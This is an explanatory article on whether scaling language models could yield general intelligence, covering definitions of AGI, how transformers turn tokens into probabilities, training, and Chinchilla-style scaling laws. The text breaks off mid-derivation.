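# Large language models as scaled-up learning over numerical representations, and whether that route leads to general intelligence

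## What exactly is being claimed?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its rival Anthropic, both run on large language models. The program converts text into lists of numbers, combines these arithmetically with billions of numbers of its own, and calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, set those billions of numbers by repeatedly making small adjustments until the predictions improved.

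The phrase "scaling up learning over numerical representations" can carry two different claims. The first is that language models are large systems that learn over numerical representations. The second is a prediction that making them larger still and training them for longer will produce general intelligence, defined for now as competence across the range of tasks that people can do or learn. The description could be right even if the prediction is wrong. Arguments about AI often slide from one to the other, as when a critic calls these systems "just" number-crunching and treats that description as settling what they could become.

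### Some vocabulary

A *model* is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps plus the numbers, set by training, that those steps use. These numbers are called *parameters*, or weights. The news outlet Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), likens them to knobs that set how strongly the model's units connect. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

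*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of training. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, and training adjusts its parameters slightly in response to its errors. *Reinforcement learning* usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program or solving an equation, and a reward for the result determines how its parameters change.

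*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), though people also use the word loosely for the hardware. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about ten years of work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second.

A *benchmark* is a test with fixed questions and known answers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because anyone can rerun them cheaply and compare results. He also warns that people who optimise for a single number tend to take shortcuts on whatever it doesn't measure.

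In discussions of scaling, "long horizons" can refer either to a long training run, with months of computation going into one model, or to a long task, one that would take a skilled person hours or weeks. A long training run does not guarantee that a model can do long tasks. GPT-3's training was enormous, but the model could not have done a day's work unsupervised. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking "time-horizon metrics" in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. By this they mean the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish unaided.

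Theorists use the word in a related sense, for how far ahead a system plans. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) point out that an agent which values each reward 5% less for every step of delay will not plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Planning 5 steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess.

### Where the idea came from

The usual starting point is Rich Sutton's very short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argued that over 70 years of AI research, methods that exploit ever more computation had beaten methods built on researchers' own understanding by a large margin. Massive search defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what people know about chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems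 that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed edge detectors. Sutton saw that in all these fields built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off. He advised building in only general methods for finding things out, and named two that seem to scale without limit, search and learning.

Sutton's essay never mentions language models. It supports scaling up learning machines in general, on the assumption that computation keeps getting cheaper. This approach succeeded in four fields, but that does not prove it will succeed in the next. One of the essay's last lines also fits current systems poorly. Sutton wanted "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but a model whose training begins with an enormous quantity of human writing contains a lot of what people have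 discovered.

GPT-3 then provided a striking example of the idea in language. It used an old, simple design but had 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. It could pick up a task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters, though nobody had built that ability in. Even so, the independent writer Gwern Branwen recalled two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that most people thought the GPT-3 paper disappointing and the expense absurd.

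Branwen had drawn the opposite conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). His strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks and so much data. He attributed a weak version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly as evolution assembled a brain, and each piece will then need a great deal of compute.

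### Three strengths of the prediction

The strong and weak versions of the claim no longer cover every position, because developers now do much more to a language model than pretrain it. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, states the scaling hypothesis as the claim that more parameters, data and compute will yield systems approaching general intelligence, "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements". The word "perhaps" matters a great deal here, because it leaves open whether scaling would be enough without those refinements.

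The strongest version of the prediction is that scaling pretraining alone is enough. As Branwen explained the argument, a model that predicted human writing as well as a human does would need to understand whatever the writers understood. But he wrote that before GPT-3 the argument "never struck me as convincing." He could imagine the approach failing because there was too little text, or because networks would keep learning surface facts and never learn to reason. He was also already guessing that the next step would be to use a large pretrained network as the backbone of an agent that learns by reinforcement.

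A more moderate version holds that scaling pretraining, reinforcement learning and the time a model spends reasoning before it answers, along with ordinary engineering, will be enough to reach general intelligence. In 2020, Branwen attributed a similar view to OpenAI and named Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, among those who held it. The bet was that simple reinforcement learning on top of large, simple networks would lead to powerful abilities, which would bring in the money for more compute.

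"Ordinary engineering" is an imprecise term. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance has fallen about threefold a year. They attribute this largely to many incremental changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Such incremental changes count as ordinary engineering, so they are consistent with the moderate version. If general intelligence turns out to need another invention as big as the transformer, the moderate version is wrong. People will disagree about how to classify advances that fall between the two.

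The most cautious version of the claim is only that some scaled-up neural network, not necessarily a language model, will reach general intelligence. Many of the field's best-known critics accept this version. Yann LeCun said before leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." But his new company, AMI Labs, is pursuing another neural system that learns over numerical representations. It compresses sights and sounds into abstract representations and makes predictions about those. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Branwen listed beside Amodei as a believer in 2020, is quoted by Transformer as saying that it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He no longer thinks scaling the existing recipe is enough, but he still sees a role for big computers.

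Rejecting all three versions takes a stronger argument than either man makes. Bakshi, a lawyer, attempts one by arguing that general intelligence also depends on evolutionary, legal and economic conditions that no advance in computation can replace. Most of the disputed evidence is narrower than that, and the same result can support one version and weaken another. For example, if reinforcement learning gives a model an ability that pretraining never did, the moderate version becomes more plausible and the boldest less so.

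### What would count as general intelligence

Whether any version comes true depends on where the finishing line is, and researchers have drawn it in at least three places.

Legg and Hutter took informal definitions from experts and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they wrote that as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

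Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that sends the agent observations and rewards, such as a coin-guessing game or chess. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its weighted rewards across E.

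Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, does very badly on this measure because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in the rest. The measure doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, so it applies to language models as well as brains. Its practical drawback is that no program can compute K exactly, so nobody can work out any agent's true score.

A second approach measures how much of the range of human abilities a system covers, and how well. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Systems of about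 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent. Narrow systems are rated separately, and the version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso. The levels measure what a system can do, regardless of the process, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that they do not require a body.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Two OpenAI models scored as follows.

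| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

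The total more than doubled in two years, but the score for storing new memories did not change, so 57% may not be a fair summary of GPT-5's abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means adequacy in every domain, since a person with an extreme deficit in one is usually impaired overall. It compares the scores that different ways of averaging produce. GPT-5 scores zero under the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

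Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, co-wrote the ten-ability definition. His own 2022 definition, which *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes, also requires "resourcefulness and reliability", which a table of averages can easily miss. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) raises a different problem: existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or allow good comparisons with human performance.

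Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill. He argues that with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system any level of skill. A person who plays chess well had to learn it using an ability that also applies to other tasks, so in people skill is good evidence of intelligence. A machine may have gained the same skill without that general ability. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could prepare for, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled.

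Chollet's formal version separates learning a skill from performing it. An "intelligent system" takes in experience and produces a "skill program", which a tester then scores on new situations. In his example, the procedure that trains a neural network on a game is the intelligent system, and the trained network is the skill program. Applied to language models, this would place the intelligence in the training procedure, which needs a great deal of data, and make the chatbot its product. But Chollet wrote before GPT-3. A model that picks up a new task from examples in its input acquires some skill itself while its parameters stay fixed, and it is not obvious whether that makes it an intelligent system or a skill program. He designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure this kind of learning in both people and machines.

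A language model could be trained on nearly everything written and do most desk work better than most professionals, but forget each job once it is over. Such a model might well be Competent or higher on Morris and colleagues' levels. Hendrycks and colleagues would score it lower for the missing memory, and Chollet would want to know how much text it needed to learn the work.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used the rival definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under the definition based on task performance but failed under those based on levels of capability, the abilities psychologists measure, and skill acquisition. One person did all the scoring, and the sources date from 2024 and 2025, so some verdicts may be out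 of date. A strong enough system would meet every definition, but until one does, people using different definitions can truthfully report opposite results for the same model.

Sarma and colleagues use another threshold, the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast depended heavily on the wording, with 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute, though. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

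## How does text become numbers, and what does training do to them?

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper on machine translation. The easiest way to see how a transformer works is to follow one sentence through it.

### From a sentence to a list of probabilities

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each with a fixed integer code. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide for programmers, gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which the tokenizer for OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o cuts into six tokens. Each space is grouped with the word that follows it.

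| Token | t | ikt | oken | (space)is | (space)great | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 83 | 8251 | 2488 | 382 | 2212 | 0 |

The splits look odd because they are based on frequency rather than linguistic rules. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from the smallest pieces of text and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample, so common words end up whole while rare ones stay in several pieces.

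The codes are only labels, so 382 being smaller than 2212 means nothing. The model uses each code to look up a row in a large table. That row is the token's *embedding*, a vector of numbers learned in training. In the original transformer, each row held 512 numbers and the vocabulary had about 37,000 tokens, so the table held roughly 19 million numbers. The model then adds a second vector to the embedding to record the token's position in the text.

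The embeddings described so far give a token the same vector in every sentence, but a token's meaning can depend on the words around it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. *Attention* is the operation that updates a token's vector with information from other tokens.

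For each token, the model multiplies the vector by three matrices of parameters to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far by taking the dot product, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. A high dot product gives that token's value more weight in the mix. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole operation is

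$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. Dividing by its square root keeps long vectors from producing scores so large that training stalls. *Softmax* turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The output would then be 0.665 times the first token's value vector, plus 0.245 times the second's and 0.090 times the third's. Attention is a weighted average of vectors, with weights that the model recomputes for each sentence.

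A model that writes from left to right must not use later tokens, because it could then copy the next word instead of predicting it. A mask sets their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The original transformer also ran eight attention operations, called *heads*, in parallel, each with its own matrices, so that different heads could pick up different relationships between words.

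A small network then processes each token's vector separately. In the original transformer, it expanded the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, replaced every negative number with zero and shrank the result back to 512. Expanding and shrinking are both matrix multiplications, and without the zeroing between them they would amount to a single one. Attention and this small network make up one layer, and the model adds the result of each to the token's vector. The original transformer had stacks of six layers, and the largest GPT-3 had 96. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a token's vector usually represents that token in the early layers and the next token by the last ones.

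If the input is "tiktoken is great", the last layer outputs a vector for "great" that is a kind of description of what should come next. The model scores every token in the vocabulary, including "!", by taking the dot product of this vector with the token's own vector. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a later draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with "So long and thanks for", where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, then adds it to the text and runs the model again.

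### One training step

Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless. The right answer for each prediction is the token that actually comes next in the training text, so nobody has to label the data.

The model's *loss* on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Heintz (2026) explains the reason for the logarithm in a university lecture. A good model should give the training text as a whole a high probability, which is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the minus sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. The last step, described by Thomas (2025) in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20*, is simply to average the losses at all positions.

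Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and the model gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The correct token is B.

| | A | B (correct) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Gradient | 0.665 | −0.755 | 0.090 |
| Score after one step | 1.335 | 1.755 | −0.090 |
| Probability after one step | 0.362 | 0.551 | 0.087 |

The loss is −ln(0.245), or 1.41, which is worse than the 1.10 from giving each token a probability of one third. The *gradient* measures how fast the loss rises as each score rises. With softmax and this loss, each token's gradient is its probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. The gradient is negative for B, so raising B's score lowers the loss. A step of size 1 subtracts the gradient from the scores, and the loss falls to about 0.60.

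Real training changes the parameters that produced the scores, including the embedding table and the matrices in every layer. It doesn't adjust the scores directly, because the next piece of text will produce new ones. An algorithm called *backpropagation* starts from the gradient on the scores and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The training program then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

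Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model for 100,000 such steps, each on about 25,000 tokens in the source language and 25,000 in the target language, which took 12 hours on eight chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. A model uses the same parameters for every sentence, so later steps tend to undo a change that helps with one sentence but hurts many others, while changes that help with many sentences accumulate.

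### Why similar words get similar vectors

The *distributional hypothesis*, the idea that you can learn something about a word's meaning from the words around it, is much older than language models. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), the American linguist Zellig Harris asked whether language has a structure that consists only of which elements occur near which others. He thought differences in meaning between words corresponded roughly to differences in their surroundings. For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" mean nearly the same thing and occur around the same words, such as "eye" and "examined". The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that you know a word by the company it keeps.

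You can test it by counting. Jurafsky and Martin take four words and report how often certain other words appear within four places of each in Wikipedia.

| | computer | data | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is already a vector. The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On these four columns, the cosine is 0.97 for cherry and strawberry and 0.02 for cherry and digital. The only information about fruit in the counts is what people wrote near these words.

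Vectors of raw counts are as long as the vocabulary and mostly zeros. *Word2vec*, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published in 2013, replaced counting with prediction. It gave each word a short vector, typically a few hundred numbers, and trained those numbers so that the dot product is high for words that occur together and low for random pairs. "Cherry" and "strawberry" both occur near "pie" and "sugar", so training pushes their vectors in the same direction.

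Training a transformer to predict the next token also tends to give similar vectors to tokens that fit the same gaps in text. Such tokens need high scores from the same final vectors, and the simplest way to get those scores is for their own vectors to be alike. An article in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes large language models as a generalisation of this older work, with the embedding table as the model's dictionary. The important difference is that word2vec had one vector for "bank", whereas a transformer's layers turn the same starting vector into different ones for a riverbank and a high-street bank.

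Nearby vectors reflect similar use, which is not quite the same as similar meaning. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but they fit many of the same sentences, so their vectors can end up close together. Whether the vectors also capture how the world works is a separate and more disputed question.

### Images, sound and movement

After the table lookup, a transformer works on a sequence of vectors, which don't have to come from words. Engineers have found ways to turn most kinds of data into such a sequence.

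A common way to turn an image into numbers is to cut it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a square is a list of 768 numbers, which a learned matrix converts into a vector of the length the transformer takes as input. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares, which the transformer processes much as it would 196 text tokens. For sound, a program can slice the recording into fractions of a second and measure the energy at each frequency, which gives one vector per slice. Or another network can replace each slice with the closest entry in a learned list of sounds, which gives integer codes like those for text.

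Robot movements can also be turned into tokens. RT-2, a model Google DeepMind published in 2023, divides the range of each component of a movement, such as how far the hand travels sideways, into 256 intervals. A command to the robot is then a short string of integers, which the model predicts as it would predict words. Such conversions make the data fit the model, but LeCun thinks predicting tokens is a bad way to learn from continuous data such as video.

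### Learning while the parameters stay fixed

Picking up a task from the input, as GPT-3 did with unscrambling anagrams, is called *in-context learning*. For example, if a user writes that "dax" means dog and "blick" means cat, then asks for a translation of "the dax chased the blick", a capable model will get it right even though the words are invented. It can't do this in a new conversation without those definitions in its input.

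How can fixed parameters learn anything? Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a partial answer that needs only a little algebra. The small network that follows attention begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of parameters, W. Suppose that attention supplies the vector a when the input contains only the question, and a + δ when it also contains some examples. Then

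$$W(a+\delta)=\left(W+\frac{W\delta\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}\right)a$$

The right-hand side is what the model would calculate with no examples and slightly different parameters. So putting examples in the input has exactly the same effect on this step as a particular change to W, although W never changes. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text, to later layers and to the normalising steps that real transformers include. Its experiments used simple linear regression, so we don't yet know how far the result explains the behaviour of large models.

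The equation holds for any δ, useful or not, so it shows that context can have the same effect as a parameter change but doesn't explain why that change would be useful. The likely explanation is pretraining. Ordinary text is full of lists, tables, glossaries and worked exercises, and a model that picks up the pattern halfway through will predict the rest better.

### How much depends on the tokens

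Even some of the largest language models used to answer "two" when asked how many Rs are in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that most people blame tokenisation. The model receives integer codes for chunks of the word, called tokens. The codes don't contain letters, so the model has to learn each token's spelling indirectly, from clues in the training text. The paper tests a remedy that builds each token's spelling into its embedding. With this change, models of 40 million to 800 million parameters could count the Rs, and they improved on both spelling and standard benchmarks.

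Still, tokenisation can't be the whole explanation. Models can learn a good deal of spelling without such help. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens perfectly, though Amber-6.7B, a model of similar size, spelled only 58.86% of its own. *CharBench* (2025) found that success at counting letters depended more on the number of letters to count than on how the tokenizer split the word, so counting itself seems to be hard for these models.

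The evidence on arithmetic points more directly to the tokenizer. Llama 3.1 8B splits numbers into three-digit groups from the left (*IGC*, 2025), whereas people place commas from the right. The token "123" therefore stands for 1,230 in the number 1234 but for 12,300 in 12345. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) found a similar arrangement in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and showed that adding commas to force right-to-left grouping made the models much better at addition. The original errors followed regular patterns, which suggests that the models were applying a systematic procedure to badly arranged input rather than guessing.

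Tokenizers can handle languages other than English badly. GPT-3's tokenizer splits the nine-character Japanese phrase for "happy birthday" into 14 tokens, while GPT-4o's splits it into eight. In a Turkish example from *TokSuite* (2025), misspelling "saatteki" (roughly "in the hour") as "saatdeki" changes only one letter but completely rearranges the tokens.

One way out is to drop the tokenizer and feed in bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers already store text. But this makes the input longer. A 200-token English passage becomes about 1,000 bytes, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), and because attention compares every position with every other, five times the length means 25 times the comparisons. The Byte Latent Transformer of 2024 reduced this computation by grouping bytes into patches, starting a new patch wherever the next byte was hard to predict. *Entropy-Driven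 Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes it as performing comparably to token models at 8 billion parameters. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the method overtakes them at around 10²² FLOP, about a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Even so, *Bolmo* (2025) observed that every leading language model still used tokens. It suggested that byte models had lagged because researchers kept training them from scratch and couldn't match the investment in token models. It therefore converted existing token models into byte models.

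The latest comparisons disagree about how much models gain from using bytes instead of tokens. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, report that byte transformers consistently outperformed token-based ones as the models grew. They used no special architecture for grouping bytes, only a modified training method and embeddings. The byte models also developed something like tokens, as certain positions came to collect information about the text just around them. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compared a byte model and a token model, each with 350 million parameters and trained on the same 10 billion bytes. The byte model was better at manipulating characters, the token model was better at recalling facts and on two multiple-choice tests, and they tied on the remaining tasks. Both models are very small by current standards, so the token model's advantage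 may not last at larger sizes. Because models can work without a tokenizer, spelling and digit errors are weak evidence against learning over numerical representations in general.

### Is the description right?

"Scaling up learning over numerical representations" accurately describes large language models, but it also describes nearly all of machine learning. A program that estimates house prices from floor area and postcode also learns over numerical representations, and you could scale it up with data on enough houses.

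Language models are distinctive in the kind of representation they use. In 1957 the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues proposed describing words by three numbers, for how pleasant, how intense and how controlling they are. "Courageous" scores 8.0, 5.5 and 7.4, and "music" scores 7.7, 5.6 and 6.5, so the two words are similar on these scales. People chose the scales, and each number has an obvious interpretation. A language model learns its numbers during training, without anyone choosing what they stand for. What it learns about a word is spread over hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and pretraining adjusts all of them solely to predict the next token.

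Describing language models as "learning over numerical representations" leaves out what the numbers represent. A transformer trained on decades of temperature readings might become a decent weather forecaster. Developers of open language models mostly use snapshots of the web, along with more carefully chosen sources such as books and Wikipedia. That material records people explaining things, arguing, and working through problems, and a good part of what the models can do presumably comes from it.

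The description also leaves out what happens after pretraining, where Jurafsky and Martin list three more stages. Instruction tuning is still next-token prediction, but on examples of instructions and good responses. Preference alignment trains the model to produce responses that people, or another model, preferred over the alternatives. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. All of this is still learning over numerical representations, but "it just predicts the next word" no longer describes the goal of training.

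Many models now use tools, such as calculators. A developer supplies a description of the tool, which the model receives as more tokens. The model writes a request, and ordinary software, which has not been trained, carries it out and returns the result as text. If the model copies the digits correctly into the request, the sum will be right even if the tokenizer split the numbers badly.

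## How does prediction improve with scale, and what could stop it?

Larger language models trained on more text reach a lower loss than smaller ones, and the improvement follows a regular curve. Developers rely on this curve to estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it. They train a series of far cheaper models, measure how the loss falls, and extend the curve.

### From the first curves to Chinchilla

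In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger amounts of data. In all four fields the error followed a *power law*, which means that, for a given task, each tenfold increase in data cut the error by the same percentage. That percentage ranged from about 15% to 55%, depending on the task. Better network designs lowered the error at every amount of data but hardly changed how quickly it fell as the data grew.

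Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found the same pattern for transformers in 2020, over a more than ten-million-fold range of compute. To make the best use of ten times the compute, they recommended training a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 followed this approach, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

This turned out to be bad advice. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had used about the same compute with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed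 Gopher on nearly every task, including by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from experiments on small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that traced it to details such as whether to count the embedding table among the parameters. Their own experiments suggest that the biggest danger in fitting such curves is choosing poor *hyperparameters*. These are the settings people fix before training, such as the size of each training step. They fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the performance of a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no curve was visible. With 64 combinations a curve appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Bad settings hurt small models most, so a researcher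 who doesn't search thoroughly can easily mistake the effect of the settings for the effect of size.

### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula that researchers still use:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain if both terms fell to zero. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

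Training compute can be estimated from N and D. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Backpropagation takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about 6ND operations. For GPT-3, that gives the 3 × 10²³ FLOP mentioned earlier.

| | N | D | Compute (FLOP) | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
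| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Gopher's problem is easy to see. It had a smaller penalty for size than Chinchilla but a much larger one for data.

The last two rows show diminishing returns. Multiplying Chinchilla's compute by 100 lowers the loss by 0.12, and multiplying it by 100 again lowers it by only 0.06 more. Each hundredfold increase halves the remaining distance to the floor of 1.69, which is very little improvement for so much compute if the loss itself is the goal.

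The improvement looks larger when the losses are converted to probabilities. A loss of 1.94 means that the smaller model gave the correct token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average, and the larger model's loss of 1.81 corresponds to about 16%. These probabilities multiply over a passage, so the larger model gives a typical passage of 1,000 tokens a probability about 10⁵³ times higher. Neither the losses nor the probabilities show what the larger model can do that the smaller one can't.

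The floor, E, exists partly because text is unpredictable. For example, a news report may introduce a witness whose name can't be predicted from the earlier text, however much the model is trained. But E also includes anything this kind of model couldn't learn even with unlimited parameters and data, so a different design might get below it. E also depends on the tokenizer and the training text.

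The floor is also hard to measure. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, read the data points off a chart in Hoffmann's paper and fitted the formula again. The original constants fitted those points poorly and conflicted with the paper's own 20-to-1 rule. The published margins of error were also too narrow. They would have required over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With them, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model ten times larger. The new floor of 1.82 is slightly higher than the loss that the old constants predict for the larger model. Returns still diminish, but by the new estimate, halving the distance to the floor takes about 50 times the compute instead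 of about 90.

Predictions are also less reliable the further they reach. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used small models to predict how well a larger one would do on school maths problems. The predictions were reliable only if some of the small models had at least about a hundredth of the larger model's compute. The bottom row of the table, at 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute, is therefore only an illustration. The same experiments suggest that a floor on loss need not limit ability. The formula fitted to success on the problems also had a floor, but it vanished once the models had about a hundred attempts at each problem.

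### Why a power law?

Nobody has established why the curve has this shape. In one attractive theory, proposed by Eric Michaud and colleagues in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), what a model learns is a long list of separate pieces of knowledge and skill. Some are needed very often, such as how to close a bracket, and others very rarely, such as the population of a particular village. In this theory, the model learns the most useful pieces first.

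Suppose that the usefulness of the piece at position k on the list is proportional to k^−(1+α), a steady decline like the one that word frequencies follow. If a model has room for the first n pieces, its remaining loss comes from all the others:

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

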